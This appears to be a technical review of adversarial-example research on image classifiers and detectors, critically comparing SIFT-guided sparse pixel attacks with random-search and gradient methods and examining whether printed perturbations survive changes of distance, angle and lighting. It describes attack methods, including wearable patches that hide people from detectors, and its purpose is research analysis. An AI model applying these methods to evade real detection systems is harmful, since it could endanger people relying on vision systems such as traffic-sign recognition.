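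Wicker and colleagues show four examples on VGG16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs. Besides the shark, which took 113 pixels, the search changed a crutch's label to bakery with 143 pixels, an ice lolly's label with 241, and a pinwheel's label to radio telescope with 287. These counts are between 0.2% and 0.6% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image. They are about what one would expect for larger pictures. Carlini and Wagner found that a sparse attack needs about ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, although their ImageNet pictures had 114 times as many pixels. But four examples, with no average or success rate, don't show how often the search works on photographs of this size.

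### Problems with the comparison

Wicker and colleagues ran only their own attack and copied the other figures from Carlini and Wagner's paper, which used different networks. On MNIST, the SIFT-guided search attacked a network with two convolutional layers, while Carlini and Wagner's had four. The images also differed, since Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images of each set. Some networks are easier to fool than others, so an unknown part of each gap in the table comes from the difference in networks.

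Another difference is that Carlini and Wagner's attacks aim at a particular wrong class, whereas the SIFT-guided search accepted any wrong label, which is usually easier. How much this matters depends on how the targeted attacker picks the class, since trying every wrong class and keeping the easiest is in effect an untargeted attack.

The units cause more trouble on CIFAR-10. According to a footnote in the SIFT paper, Carlini and Wagner's 5.8 is in pixels and the other columns are in colour values, so the 5.8 should be somewhere between 5.8 and 17.4 colour values. The SIFT-guided search changes a whole pixel with each move, so its 9 colour values would be only about three pixels, and it may have beaten Carlini and Wagner's attack. Yet Wicker and colleagues conclude that it did not. In Wu and colleagues' later benchmark, where all results are in pixels, the SIFT program averages 9.19. This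 suggests that the original 9 was also in pixels and that the footnote is wrong, but the benchmark used a different network, so this isn't certain.

The L0 distance also doesn't measure how much each pixel changes, and the SIFT-guided search always pushed pixels to an extreme value. A white dot on a dark coat counts the same as a slight change of shade, so two attacks with equal scores can look very different to a person. Larger changes also tend to reduce the number of pixels an attack needs, so it is unfair to compare the search with attacks that change each pixel less.

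### The same program on shared networks

Wu and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They trained one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, then ran six attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each set. They allowed ten minutes per image and counted the changed pixels. SafeCV is the program from the SIFT paper.

| Attack | How it chooses pixels | MNIST: pixels (seconds) | CIFAR-10: pixels (seconds) |
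|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | measured sensitivity, then A* search | 6.11 (4.1) | 2.86 (5.1) |
| Carlini-Wagner | gradients | 7.07 (17.1) | 3.52 (15.6) |
| L0-TRE | measured sensitivity | 10.85 (0.2) | 2.62 (0.3) |
| DLV | tree search in a SIFT mode | 13.02 (180.8) | 3.52 (157.7) |
| SafeCV | tree search from SIFT keypoints | 27.96 (12.4) | 9.19 (26.3) |
| JSMA | derivatives | 33.86 (3.2) | 19.61 (0.8) |

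SafeCV still beats JSMA, but it now needs four times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. It also loses its speed advantage. Wicker and colleagues had written that JSMA takes several minutes per image and that Carlini and Wagner's attack takes ten times longer than JSMA. But on the same machine, JSMA took about three seconds or less, and Carlini and Wagner's attack was faster than SafeCV on CIFAR-10.

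The two attacks that measure sensitivity get their locations from the network instead of the image. In its quickest form, L0-TRE, from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), changes one pixel at a time and records how far the network's confidence falls. It ranks the pixels by that fall and applies the changes in order until the label flips. Then it looks for changes it can undo while keeping the image misclassified. None of this requires gradients. DeepGame adapts the same ranking to divide the image into groups of pixels, and A* then searches within them.

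SafeCV's gap from these two suggests that keypoints are a worse guide than the network's own responses, but the attacks also search differently. DLV, an earlier program by some of the same researchers, apparently used SIFT too, since its listed settings include a mode named "sift_twoPlayer" with 150 features. In the table, DLV needed less than half as many pixels as SafeCV on both sets, but it took about 15 times as long on MNIST and six times as long on CIFAR-10. So two programs that both use SIFT can differ by more than a factor of two in the pixels they need, presumably because of how they search and for how long.

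Another weakness of the averages is that they cover only the images on which an attack succeeded, and the paper gives no success rates. An attack that fails on difficult images therefore gets a better average. DeepGame's settings capped the distance at 30 pixels, so its average left out any image that needed more. SafeCV's average was close to 28, with a standard deviation of almost 18, so many of its results must have been above 30. The cap probably made little difference to DeepGame, whose results had a standard deviation of only 2.5, but a table of success rates at fixed pixel counts would have avoided this problem.

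Ruan and colleagues published a very similar comparison, but it probably shares most of its runs with the one in the table above, so it is probably not an independent test. They report that L0-TRE was 18 times as fast as JSMA, 100 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1,050 times as fast as DLV, and the times in the table give almost exactly these ratios. The exception is SafeCV. They report that L0-TRE was 357 times as fast as SafeCV on MNIST, while the table gives a ratio of only about 73. SafeCV's settings differed slightly between the two papers, with a simulation cutoff on MNIST of 100 in one and 75 in the other.

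Two of the three people who wrote the SIFT paper also worked on both of these benchmarks, which makes a mistake in running SafeCV less likely. But both benchmark papers introduced a newer program, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the older ones they compare it with.

### Starting from random pixels

If keypoints are important, attacks that ignore them should work poorly. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began with a very simple attack. They replaced the value of one randomly chosen pixel and checked whether the label changed. They called a pixel critical if changing it alone made the network err. For each of 1,000 test images per dataset, they made half as many trials as the image had pixels. On CIFAR-10, at the strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried were critical.

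That setting gave pixels values far outside the range of a real image, so location matters more than the 80% suggests for an attacker who has to produce a valid picture. The result does show that a strong enough change can work almost anywhere in a small image. For ImageNet photographs, where one pixel has less influence, the experiment changed random sets of 50 pixels at a time, with up to 5,000 trials per image. Stronger changes again made it easier to find a set that worked.

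MNIST behaved differently, with fewer critical pixels than CIFAR-10. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's explanation is that most of a digit image is blank background, where a change is less likely to matter. This is some of the best evidence for keypoints, although they did not collect it for that purpose. SIFT responds to contrast, so its keypoints tend to lie on or near the pen strokes, and a search that starts there wastes fewer trials on empty space. But any rule that avoids blank areas would have the same advantage. (Their method may also have contributed to the difference, because it keeps the sign of a pixel's normalised value. If the background is negative, as is usual after normalisation, the attack makes it darker instead of drawing a white dot on it.)

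Their second attack keeps every pixel within the valid range and learns where to look:

1. It picks 10% of the image's pixels at random as candidates.
2. It tests a change to each candidate and records the probability that the network gives the correct class.
3. It changes the five pixels that lower this probability most.
4. It takes the pixels in small squares around those five as the next candidates, and repeats for up to 150 rounds.

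The attack therefore can't change more than 750 pixels. It fooled the networks on more than 90% of the MNIST images they had classified correctly and on about 97% of those from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the rate was between 79% and 85% for three networks but only 48% for the 19-layer VGG network. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report the share of pixels changed in successful attacks, and the counts below are calculated from it.

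| Images | Local search from random pixels | SIFT-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 to 18 pixels | 14.1, or 27.96 in the later benchmark |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 to 38 pixels | 9, or 9.19 in the later benchmark |
| ImageNet | 201 to 276 pixels | 113 to 287 in four examples |

The SIFT-guided search needs to change about as many pixels as the local search on MNIST and ImageNet, and far fewer on CIFAR-10. The difference on CIFAR-10 shouldn't be credited to SIFT, because the networks and other parts of the methods also differed. The local search multiplies a pixel's normalised value by 1.5, wrapping it round if it leaves the valid range, whereas the SIFT-guided search sets the pixel to black or white. The local search also changes five pixels per round and has no step for undoing unnecessary changes.

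Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also checked whether their search had found pixels that the network is sensitive to. They ranked each ImageNet image's pixels by saliency, which is the size of the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to that pixel. The top 10% of pixels contained more than 23% of the pixels the search changed, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The search therefore favored salient pixels without computing the gradient, though about three quarters of the pixels it changed were outside the top 10%. Wicker and colleagues could have made the same check for SIFT by counting how many highly salient pixels lie near keypoints, which takes only one gradient per image and no attack.

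### Random search with a fixed number of pixels

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, developed random placement much further. Their attack fixes the number of pixels to change, k, in advance. It starts with k pixels chosen uniformly at random and gives each a random colour from the eight in which red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum. At every step, it restores some of the changed pixels to their original values, changes the same number of new ones and queries the network. It keeps the swap only if it lowers the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. When k is 50, the attack swaps seven or eight pixels at a time at first and one at a time by the end.

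They tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs with two networks, VGG-16-BN (VGG16 with an extra normalisation step) and ResNet-50. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified after an attack on at most 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. PGD₀ is a version of projected gradient descent for sparse attacks, and JSMA-CE is a simplified JSMA that can handle ImageNet. CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein published in 2019, first tests all eight extreme colours on every pixel, which takes 401,408 queries. It then samples combinations of the most promising changes.

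| Attack | How it chooses pixels | Queries allowed | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | random swaps | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀ | true gradients | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | tests every pixel | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ | estimated gradients | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| JSMA-CE | estimated gradients | 10,000 | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| JSMA-CE | true gradients | white-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |

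These percentages include images that the network got wrong before the attack, about a quarter of the total for VGG-16-BN. Including them inflates the success rates of the weaker attacks most. JSMA-CE with estimated gradients fooled VGG-16-BN on only 33.5% of the images that it had classified correctly. Sparse-RS fooled it on 97.6% of them, with an average of 737 queries and a median of 88. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled both networks on every image that they had classified correctly, and the median fell to 25 queries for VGG-16-BN and 49 for ResNet-50. The CornerSearch figures come from only 100 images because the attack is so slow. CornerSearch was also designed to change as few pixels as possible rather than to work within a fixed budget of 50.

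Surprisingly, random search beat both attacks that used true gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, which can be quite different from the combined effect of the very large changes a sparse attack makes to a few pixels at once. Croce and colleagues also point out that the set of images within a given L0 distance is discrete in structure, so it doesn't suit methods that take small continuous steps. SIFT's ranking, which is based on local contrast, doesn't measure how changes to a pixel affect the network, even tiny ones. If true gradients are an imperfect guide to where large changes will work, there is little reason to expect local contrast to be a better one.

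Random search did not win every test. When Croce and colleagues set a limit of 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS dropped to 92.8% on VGG-16-BN and 88.8% on ResNet-50, still slightly ahead of the best white-box attack, PDPGD, at 89.6% and 87.2%. The drop shows how much the choice of unit matters, which is the problem with the CIFAR-10 column in the SIFT paper. In targeted attacks with 150 colour values, PDPGD beat Sparse-RS, 92.8% to 90.8% on VGG-16-BN and 94.2% to 80.0% on ResNet-50.

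With 150 whole pixels, however, targeted Sparse-RS reached the chosen class on 98.2% of images for VGG-16-BN and 95.6% for ResNet-50, using an average of 9,895 and 14,470 queries respectively. The SIFT-guided search changed at least 572 pixels in each of its four targeted runs, but those runs were unrefined illustrations, not its best results.

Sometimes an attacker has to keep all the changed pixels together, as with a sticker. For a square patch of 20 by 20 pixels, a related method by Croce and colleagues updates the patch's contents four times, then tries moving it once, and repeats. It tries positions closer to the current one as the search goes on. Within 10,000 queries, it fooled VGG-16-BN on 87.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 79.5%. A white-box attack that also optimises the patch's position fooled them on 98.3% and 82.2%, and a black-box method that places its patch by reinforcement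 learning fooled them on 46.1% and 49.0%.

### Where the settings differ

Success rates from different papers are easy to misread. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks and found that new papers often don't compare their method with the best existing ones. It also developed a framework for stating the assumptions behind each success rate, so that readers can tell which comparisons are invalid.

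By that standard, the difference between the SIFT-guided search's results and those of Sparse-RS doesn't isolate the effect of keypoints. Both attacks query the network, but they use different information from it. Sparse-RS uses the scores, so it can detect when a swap brings the image closer to a wrong label, even before the label changes. The reward in the SIFT paper ignores the scores, so a play that almost succeeds gets no more reward than one that achieves nothing over the same distance. Sparse-RS can also choose from eight colours, while the SIFT-guided search has only black and white, and it can drop a bad pixel at any step.

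The comparison does show that a sparse black-box attack doesn't need keypoints to work well. Starting from random pixels, Sparse-RS fooled a network closely related to VGG16 on almost every image by changing 50 pixels, fewer than half as many as were changed in the best of the four SIFT examples. Keypoints might still make a search faster, and Croce and colleagues' analysis of a simplified case gives an idea of how much.

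### How much a good starting point could save

Suppose that an image has d pixels, that each can be either changed or left alone, and that the effects of the changes simply add up. Call the m most damaging changes "good". The attacker wants all k changed pixels to be good ones and swaps one pixel per query. When i of them are already good, a swap makes progress if it removes one of the k − i others, which has probability (k − i)/k, and brings in one of the m − i good ones not yet in use, which has probability (m − i)/(d − k). The average waiting time for each step is one divided by the product of these probabilities. Adding up the steps gives the expected number of queries:

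E = k(d − k) · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

For a photograph with 50,176 pixels, k = 50 and the top tenth of changes counted as good, this comes to about 2,260 queries. If the attacker searches only near keypoints, and these areas cover a tenth of the image but contain a quarter of the good pixels, then d falls to about 5,018, m falls to about 1,254, and the search takes about 920 queries. The search is about two and a half times as fast because good pixels are two and a half times as common near the keypoints.

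In this model, the benefit of keypoints depends on how much more common good pixels are near them than elsewhere. If good pixels are equally common everywhere, keypoints don't help, and if they are less common near keypoints, starting there is worse than starting at random. In real networks, effects don't simply add up, and a search that learns as it goes will reduce the difference. Wicker and colleagues expect random starting weights to slow their own search, but they don't measure by how much.

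### A direct test

The most direct test would be to run the same attack twice, once from keypoints and once from random locations. Neither the SIFT paper nor the two later benchmarks include this test. Wu and colleagues came close, since DeepGame lets the user choose how to divide the image into features. They illustrate divisions based on the network's sensitivity, SIFT and superpixels (clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours), but their benchmark and convergence experiments use only the sensitivity-based division.

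A fair test would keep the network, the images, the permitted pixel values, the number of queries and the search itself the same, and change only the distribution from which the search first draws its pixels. Uniform random placement isn't enough as the only alternative, because SIFT's mixture differs from it in several ways that each need their own control. The mixture puts pixels in clusters, avoids blank areas and may favour the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject.

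| Starting distribution | What a win for keypoints over it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Uniform over all pixels | that location makes no difference |
| The same Gaussians, moved to random positions | that clustering alone explains the benefit |
| Pixels weighted by local contrast, without SIFT | that avoiding blank areas is enough |
| Keypoints from a different image | that the typical layout of a photograph is enough |

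The SIFT program's random plays never update their weights, so a poor starting distribution would limit the program throughout. Before the test, the experimenter should also let the plays use the updated weights, or run the test with and without this change.

The result should be a curve for each distribution, showing the share of images fooled after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries at a fixed number of pixels. The curves will separate early and then meet if keypoints only help the search succeed sooner, but the gap will remain if they lead to places the search would not otherwise find. A thousand images would be enough to see a moderate effect. When about half the attacks succeed, the standard error of the difference between two separate groups of 1,000 is about 2.2 percentage points, and using the same images for every distribution would normally reduce it.

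## Does SIFT's invariance make a perturbation survive changes of scale, angle and light?

A perturbed road sign is dangerous only if it keeps fooling a camera as the camera moves. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that most of their perturbed stop signs no longer fooled the detector when the distance or angle changed. Wicker and colleagues replied that their attack avoids this problem because SIFT is invariant to scale and rotation. They supported this with one printed picture, but the conclusion doesn't follow from SIFT's invariance. Perturbations can survive such changes, and the best evidence comes from a different method, in which the attacker computes the perturbation over many rotated, resized and relit copies of the image.

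### The stop signs

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window. They used the first 100 to attack YOLO, a network that locates and labels objects in a picture, and the last 30 to attack a traffic-sign classifier. They ran three white-box attacks: FGSM with a step of 51 brightness levels out of 255 (more than three times the common budget of 16), iterative FGSM, and Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they compare to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. The table gives the destruction rate, the share of adversarial examples that no longer fool the network once printed and photographed.

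| Network attacked | Attack | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative FGSM | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | Szegedy's method | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | FGSM | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative FGSM | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | Szegedy's method | 90% | 100% |

The effect of distance is clearest in the iterative attack on YOLO. About two thirds of its examples still worked at half a metre, but only about one in seven did at a metre and a half.

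These percentages come from small numbers. YOLO is poor at detecting small objects, and at 1.5 metres it detected only 28 of the 100 clean prints. The destruction rates match fractions of the clean prints it detected, which numbered 65 and 28 at the two distances for the YOLO attacks, and 20 and 9 for the classifier attacks. The 22% in the table is therefore two signs out of nine. The classifier attacks were apparently tested on YOLO as well, so those perturbations also had to fool a network they were not computed on.

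The 22% is still interesting because the perturbation worked better from further away in this case. Lu and colleagues think this is because the perturbations computed on the classifier had coarser patterns, which a camera can still pick up at a distance. They conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and loses its effect closer or further away.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints, which were still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO misclassified one perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the rest. In the laboratory, a perturbed sign about 20 centimetres from the camera was misclassified as a toilet at only one angle. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames and would then classify the sign correctly.

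Their title is stronger than their conclusion. They wrote about existing perturbation methods, none of which accounted for camera movement, and left open whether someone could make an adversarial example that works from most viewpoints. If no one could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### The traffic light

Wicker and colleagues photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford and ran their SIFT-guided search on the pictures, again targeting YOLO. They printed one altered picture, in which the search had turned a few pixels white, and photographed it at several angles and distances. In the photographs they show, YOLO labels the traffic lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens, and once as a pizza. It labels the clean print correctly, so the printing alone doesn't explain the errors. They attribute the result to their approach being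 "inherently scale and rotationally invariant".

One surviving picture doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, who had not claimed that none could survive and many of whose own examples had survived at half a metre. To show that the SIFT-guided attack does better, Wicker and colleagues would have needed many printed images and a success rate for each distance and angle. They don't report how many photographs they took or how often YOLO gave the right answer. They would also have needed a control with the same number of white pixels, chosen by the same search but placed without SIFT. Without it, the result could be due to the strength of the changes, YOLO's weakness on that picture or a lucky choice of picture.

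In October 2017, Lu's group published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. It had changed its position by December, when *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported the first adversarial examples that fooled detectors.

### From the detector to the network

SIFT's invariance does not by itself show that a perturbation will survive changes to the image. SIFT can find the same keypoint after the image is shrunk or rotated, but a perturbation there keeps working only if the network also responds to it as it did before.

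If a network gives every image the same label as its transformed copy, a successful perturbation always survives the transformation, whether it is at a keypoint, in a corner or spread over the whole image. Similarly, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Can we have it all?* that if a classifier is exactly invariant to a rotation, the highest fooling rate any attack can reach within a given L∞ limit is the same on rotated images as on upright ones.

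So keypoints add nothing if the network is exactly invariant, and otherwise they don't guarantee that a perturbation will survive. A real network might still react more consistently to changes near keypoints than to changes elsewhere, but that would be a property of the network, and showing it would require a control like the one missing from the Oxford test.

A perturbation can fail under a change of scale too small to affect most of SIFT's keypoints. In a 2017 demonstration by OpenAI, an ordinary perturbation made the network Inception-v3 label a tabby cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. In a picture 299 pixels wide, the network's usual input size, this enlargement moves every point by less than half a pixel, so SIFT would find almost every keypoint again.

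### What resizing, turning and relighting do to a pixel

This is partly because these changes alter the perturbation itself. For example, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves an image's width and height. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker has raised one pixel by 1, the block's average rises by only 0.25. A second halving reduces this to about 0.06. An eight-by-eight patch aligned with the blocks keeps its full strength both times, though it covers fewer pixels.

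Shrinking the image also weakens patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, which gradient attacks often produce. Halving the image removes the pattern if neighbouring pixels alternate between +ε and −ε, and reduces the average size of the change to 0.375ε if the signs are random.

SIFT avoids this loss because a keypoint is usually much wider than a pixel. When the image shrinks by half, a pale blob 16 pixels across becomes 8 pixels across, and SIFT looks for it at that size. A single white pixel that an attacker places on the blob is too small to survive shrinking in the same way. The attack changes one pixel at a time, but it would share more of the keypoint's stability if it recoloured an area as wide as the keypoint.

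Changes in lighting have similar effects, but pixel values also can't go above 1 or below 0. The table shows what happens to a white pixel on a grey background.

| Change to the image | Ground | Pixel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Brighter by 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 (clipped) | 0.3 |
| Darker by 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Half the contrast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Twice the contrast | 0.8 | 1 (clipped) | 0.2 |
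| Half the size | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Clipping matters especially for the SIFT-guided attack, which always pushes pixels to an extreme value. A white pixel can't get any brighter, so brightening the image reduces the pixel's contrast with its surroundings. Darkening the image does the same to a black pixel.

A quarter-turn moves every pixel value to a new position without changing it, so the perturbation keeps its full strength. If the network's prediction then changes, the cause lies entirely in the network. A small rotation usually moves the perturbed pixel to a position between grid points. In the worst case, interpolation splits the perturbation among four neighbouring pixels, each of which gets about a quarter of it.

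The extreme pixel values may explain the results on the Oxford photographs even without SIFT. After the image is halved in size, the white pixel in the table still differs from its background by 0.15, or 38 brightness levels. That is more than twice the change a common L∞ limit allows at full size.

### Optimising over the transformations

The attacker can instead account for resizing, rotation and lighting when optimizing the perturbation. In the linear approximation, a perturbation δ raises the network's loss by w · δ, where w is the gradient. After a transformation g, the increase is w′ · gδ, where w′ is the gradient at the transformed image. An ordinary attack uses only w, but a perturbation that works in both cases must have a positive dot product with both w and w′, once w′ is mapped back to the original image's coordinates.

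Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general method for this, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as random rotations within some range, and a wrong label y. The attack then searches for the image x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T.

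The first term is the average log-probability of the wrong label over the transformed images. The second is the average visible difference d between the transformed versions of the perturbed and original images, weighted by λ. At every step, the attack draws new transformations, averages the gradients computed through them and uses the result to update the image. This requires access to the network's gradients.

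Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs, choosing a wrong label at random for each. They combined scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, small changes in brightness, noise, and shifts within the frame. Over 1,000 random transformations per image, the network gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. They drew the test transformations from the same distribution they had used to make the perturbations, so these results don't show how well the perturbed images work under transformations outside it.

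They also computed colour patterns for ten 3D models, with 20 target labels each. Over random simulated views, the network gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, but the standard deviation was almost 22 percentage points, so the attack worked much less well on some objects. In a harder test, they 3D-printed two of the objects and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and correctly in only 2%. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. Real lighting and printing errors only roughly match the simulated ones, so these results show that the method can work beyond its own simulations, although they cover only two objects.

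This robustness requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that an example needs a smaller change to survive rotation alone than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Their three-dimensional examples had about 100 times as much visible change per pixel as the flat ones. No perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

OpenAI applied the same idea to the cat picture by optimising it over randomly rescaled copies. The resulting picture fooled the network at all the desired sizes, even when only the cat's own pixels could change. When the optimisation also included random rotations, shifts and noise, the picture still fooled the network under those changes. This answered the question Lu and colleagues had left open, without using a keypoint detector.

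### A cheaper approximation

EOT is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every transformed copy. In *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021), Xiang, Su and colleagues compute one gradient, on the untransformed image, and average shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of it. They assume the gradient changes little when the image moves slightly. This is a strong assumption because a typical network's gradient can change abruptly, and they acknowledge that such networks don't strictly satisfy it.

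The averaging is fast because it takes only two convolutions. Averaging shifted copies of a gradient is the same as blurring it with a fixed kernel. Rotation and scaling become approximate shifts in polar coordinates, where the axes are angle and distance from the centre. The method therefore blurs the gradient once, converts it to polar coordinates, blurs it again and converts it back.

Xiang and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The DIM (diversity input method) attack randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The last column is for images rotated by 30 degrees, shifted by 20 pixels in each direction and halved in size.

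| Attack | Upright | Rotated 30° | Rotated, shifted and halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 56.8% | 38.7% |
| PGD with averaged gradient | 100% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| DIM | 100% | 94.6% | 70.7% |
| DIM with averaged gradient | 99.9% | 95.3% | 90.0% |
| EOT | 82.3% | 82.4% | 52.6% |

The new estimator greatly improves plain PGD. It adds almost nothing to DIM under rotation alone, but helps considerably when the image is also smaller. Rotation doesn't weaken EOT, as expected from its design, but EOT reaches only 82.3% on upright images, where PGD reaches 100%. Part of its deficit must therefore come from how Xiang and colleagues configured it. The difference in running time is clearer, with EOT taking 56,580 seconds for 1,000 examples and the averaged gradient with DIM taking 566.

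They also printed the adversarial images and photographed them in three set-ups. Inception-v3 correctly classified 18.0–24.3% of the EOT images, 11.8–15.3% of the DIM images, and 5.5–10.5% of the images made with DIM and the averaged gradient. The comparison has no figure for clean prints, so some of these errors may come from the printing and photography. The new method's perturbations look smoother than DIM's and have circular patterns. Broad, smooth changes lose less when a camera blurs and resamples them.

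### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Optimising over transformations is now a standard part of making physical attacks, as *AdvScene* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) optimises its attack on traffic signs over perspective changes of up to 35 degrees on each axis, a range of distances and changes in camera exposure. The attack includes only effects its designers considered realistic, because overly complex transformations make it hard to find a good perturbation.

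*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests printed traffic signs at several distances and angles, and reports that success still falls as the camera moves away. As in the stop-sign experiment, the prints were on A4 paper, so the signs were much smaller than real ones. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that patterned objects optimised in simulation under varied lighting lost only a little effectiveness in front of a real robot's camera, and attributes the loss to lighting, shadows and print quality.

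In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) address the loss from rescaling in patches that a person can wear to hide from a detector. They point out that resizing mixes neighbouring colours and so weakens fine patterns. At each training step, their method groups the patch's pixels into superpixels by position and colour, and gives each group a single colour. It then applies random rotations, sizes and lighting, pastes the patch onto pictures of people, and adjusts the groups' colours and boundaries to make detection less likely.

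The resulting patch has solid areas instead of fine grain. Bagley and colleagues report that it works better than earlier designs, both in digital tests and in front of a camera, where they displayed the patches on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard figures. This design also involves a trade-off, since more superpixels allow a stronger but less robust attack.

Strong, broad changes also survive file compression better. JPEG describes each block of eight by eight pixels as a sum of patterns, from uniform to very fine, and rounds the strength of each. Changing one pixel by 16 brightness levels alters no pattern's strength by more than 4, and the smallest rounding step in the standard's example table for brightness is 10, so on a plain patch of sky the change can vanish completely. A change of 255 levels alters the strength of some patterns by about 60, so it leaves a smudge.

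*VIPA* (2026) tests an attack that projects patterns onto a scene. It uses 20 previously unseen viewpoints and records the distance and the horizontal and vertical angles of each. At every viewpoint, it projects and photographs the patterns from all the competing methods in turn. The same procedure could test the SIFT claim fairly by comparing keypoint with non-keypoint placements, a control that the traffic-light test lacked.

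### Does an invariant network resist attack better?

Invariance in the network may make perturbations survive, and it can also make them easier to find. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple problem in which each of two classes contains a single image. One image is a white dot on grey and the other is a black dot on grey, where grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1.

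A linear classifier that can use the dot's position fails only after a change of Euclidean length 1, which amounts to erasing the dot. A linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot is has to weight all pixels equally, so it can use only their sum, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. In an image with d pixels, lowering every pixel by slightly more than 1/d makes the white dot's sum negative and changes the label. This change has a length of only about 1/√d, or 0.036 for a 28-by-28-pixel image, and is invisible.

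Singla and colleagues prove that very wide convolutional networks of a certain kind behave the same way on this problem, and they find the same pattern in ordinary trained networks. In their most controlled experiment, they trained networks on MNIST that differed only in the padding around the image. A random shift left a network's label unchanged 18% of the time with no padding and 98% of the time with full padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks.

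Their comparisons of larger networks are weaker evidence. On ImageNet, AlexNet labels shifted images consistently 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it is more robust than they are. But AlexNet also differs from them in many other ways and is less accurate on clean images.

Singla and colleagues also found a case in which the relationship reverses and the convolutional network is harder to fool. They trained both kinds of network on artificial data made of waves, where shifting an example produces only a mixture of waves already in its class. With 50 examples per class, the average perturbation needed to fool the convolutional network was 0.272, compared with 0.129 for the network without built-in invariance. With random vectors instead of waves, the averages were 0.033 for the convolutional network and 0.113 for the other. They tentatively suggest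 that invariance makes a network easier to fool when the shifted copies bring the classes closer together.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar conflict for rotation. They trained networks on randomly rotated images. As they widened the range of angles, the networks' labels became more stable under rotation, but the networks became less robust to small L∞ perturbations. Networks trained on adversarial examples instead resisted larger perturbations but became less stable under rotation.

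They also prove that the conflict is unavoidable in an artificial problem, where one feature gives the right answer with probability p and many others are individually noisy but informative together. If a classifier's accuracy on randomly transformed inputs is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under attack is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p. With p = 0.9 and 95% accuracy on transformed inputs, this limit is about 89%, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is large.

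*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) had already proved a related result for an attacker who picks the worst rotation or shift. In its example, one strong feature can move to any of 49 positions. A classifier can resist this movement by ignoring all 49 positions, but then it must rely on weak features that small noise can overturn.

In practice, the conflict may come partly from how the network is trained. Kamath and colleagues found that a network trained for one kind of robustness and then the other loses the first. When they perturbed randomly transformed images and gradually made both the transformations and the perturbations harder, they got a better balance between the two kinds.

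*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) reports that networks built so that their internal features rotate with the image are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. This is compatible with the trade-off, because a geometric attack moves the image instead of adding small changes to its pixels.

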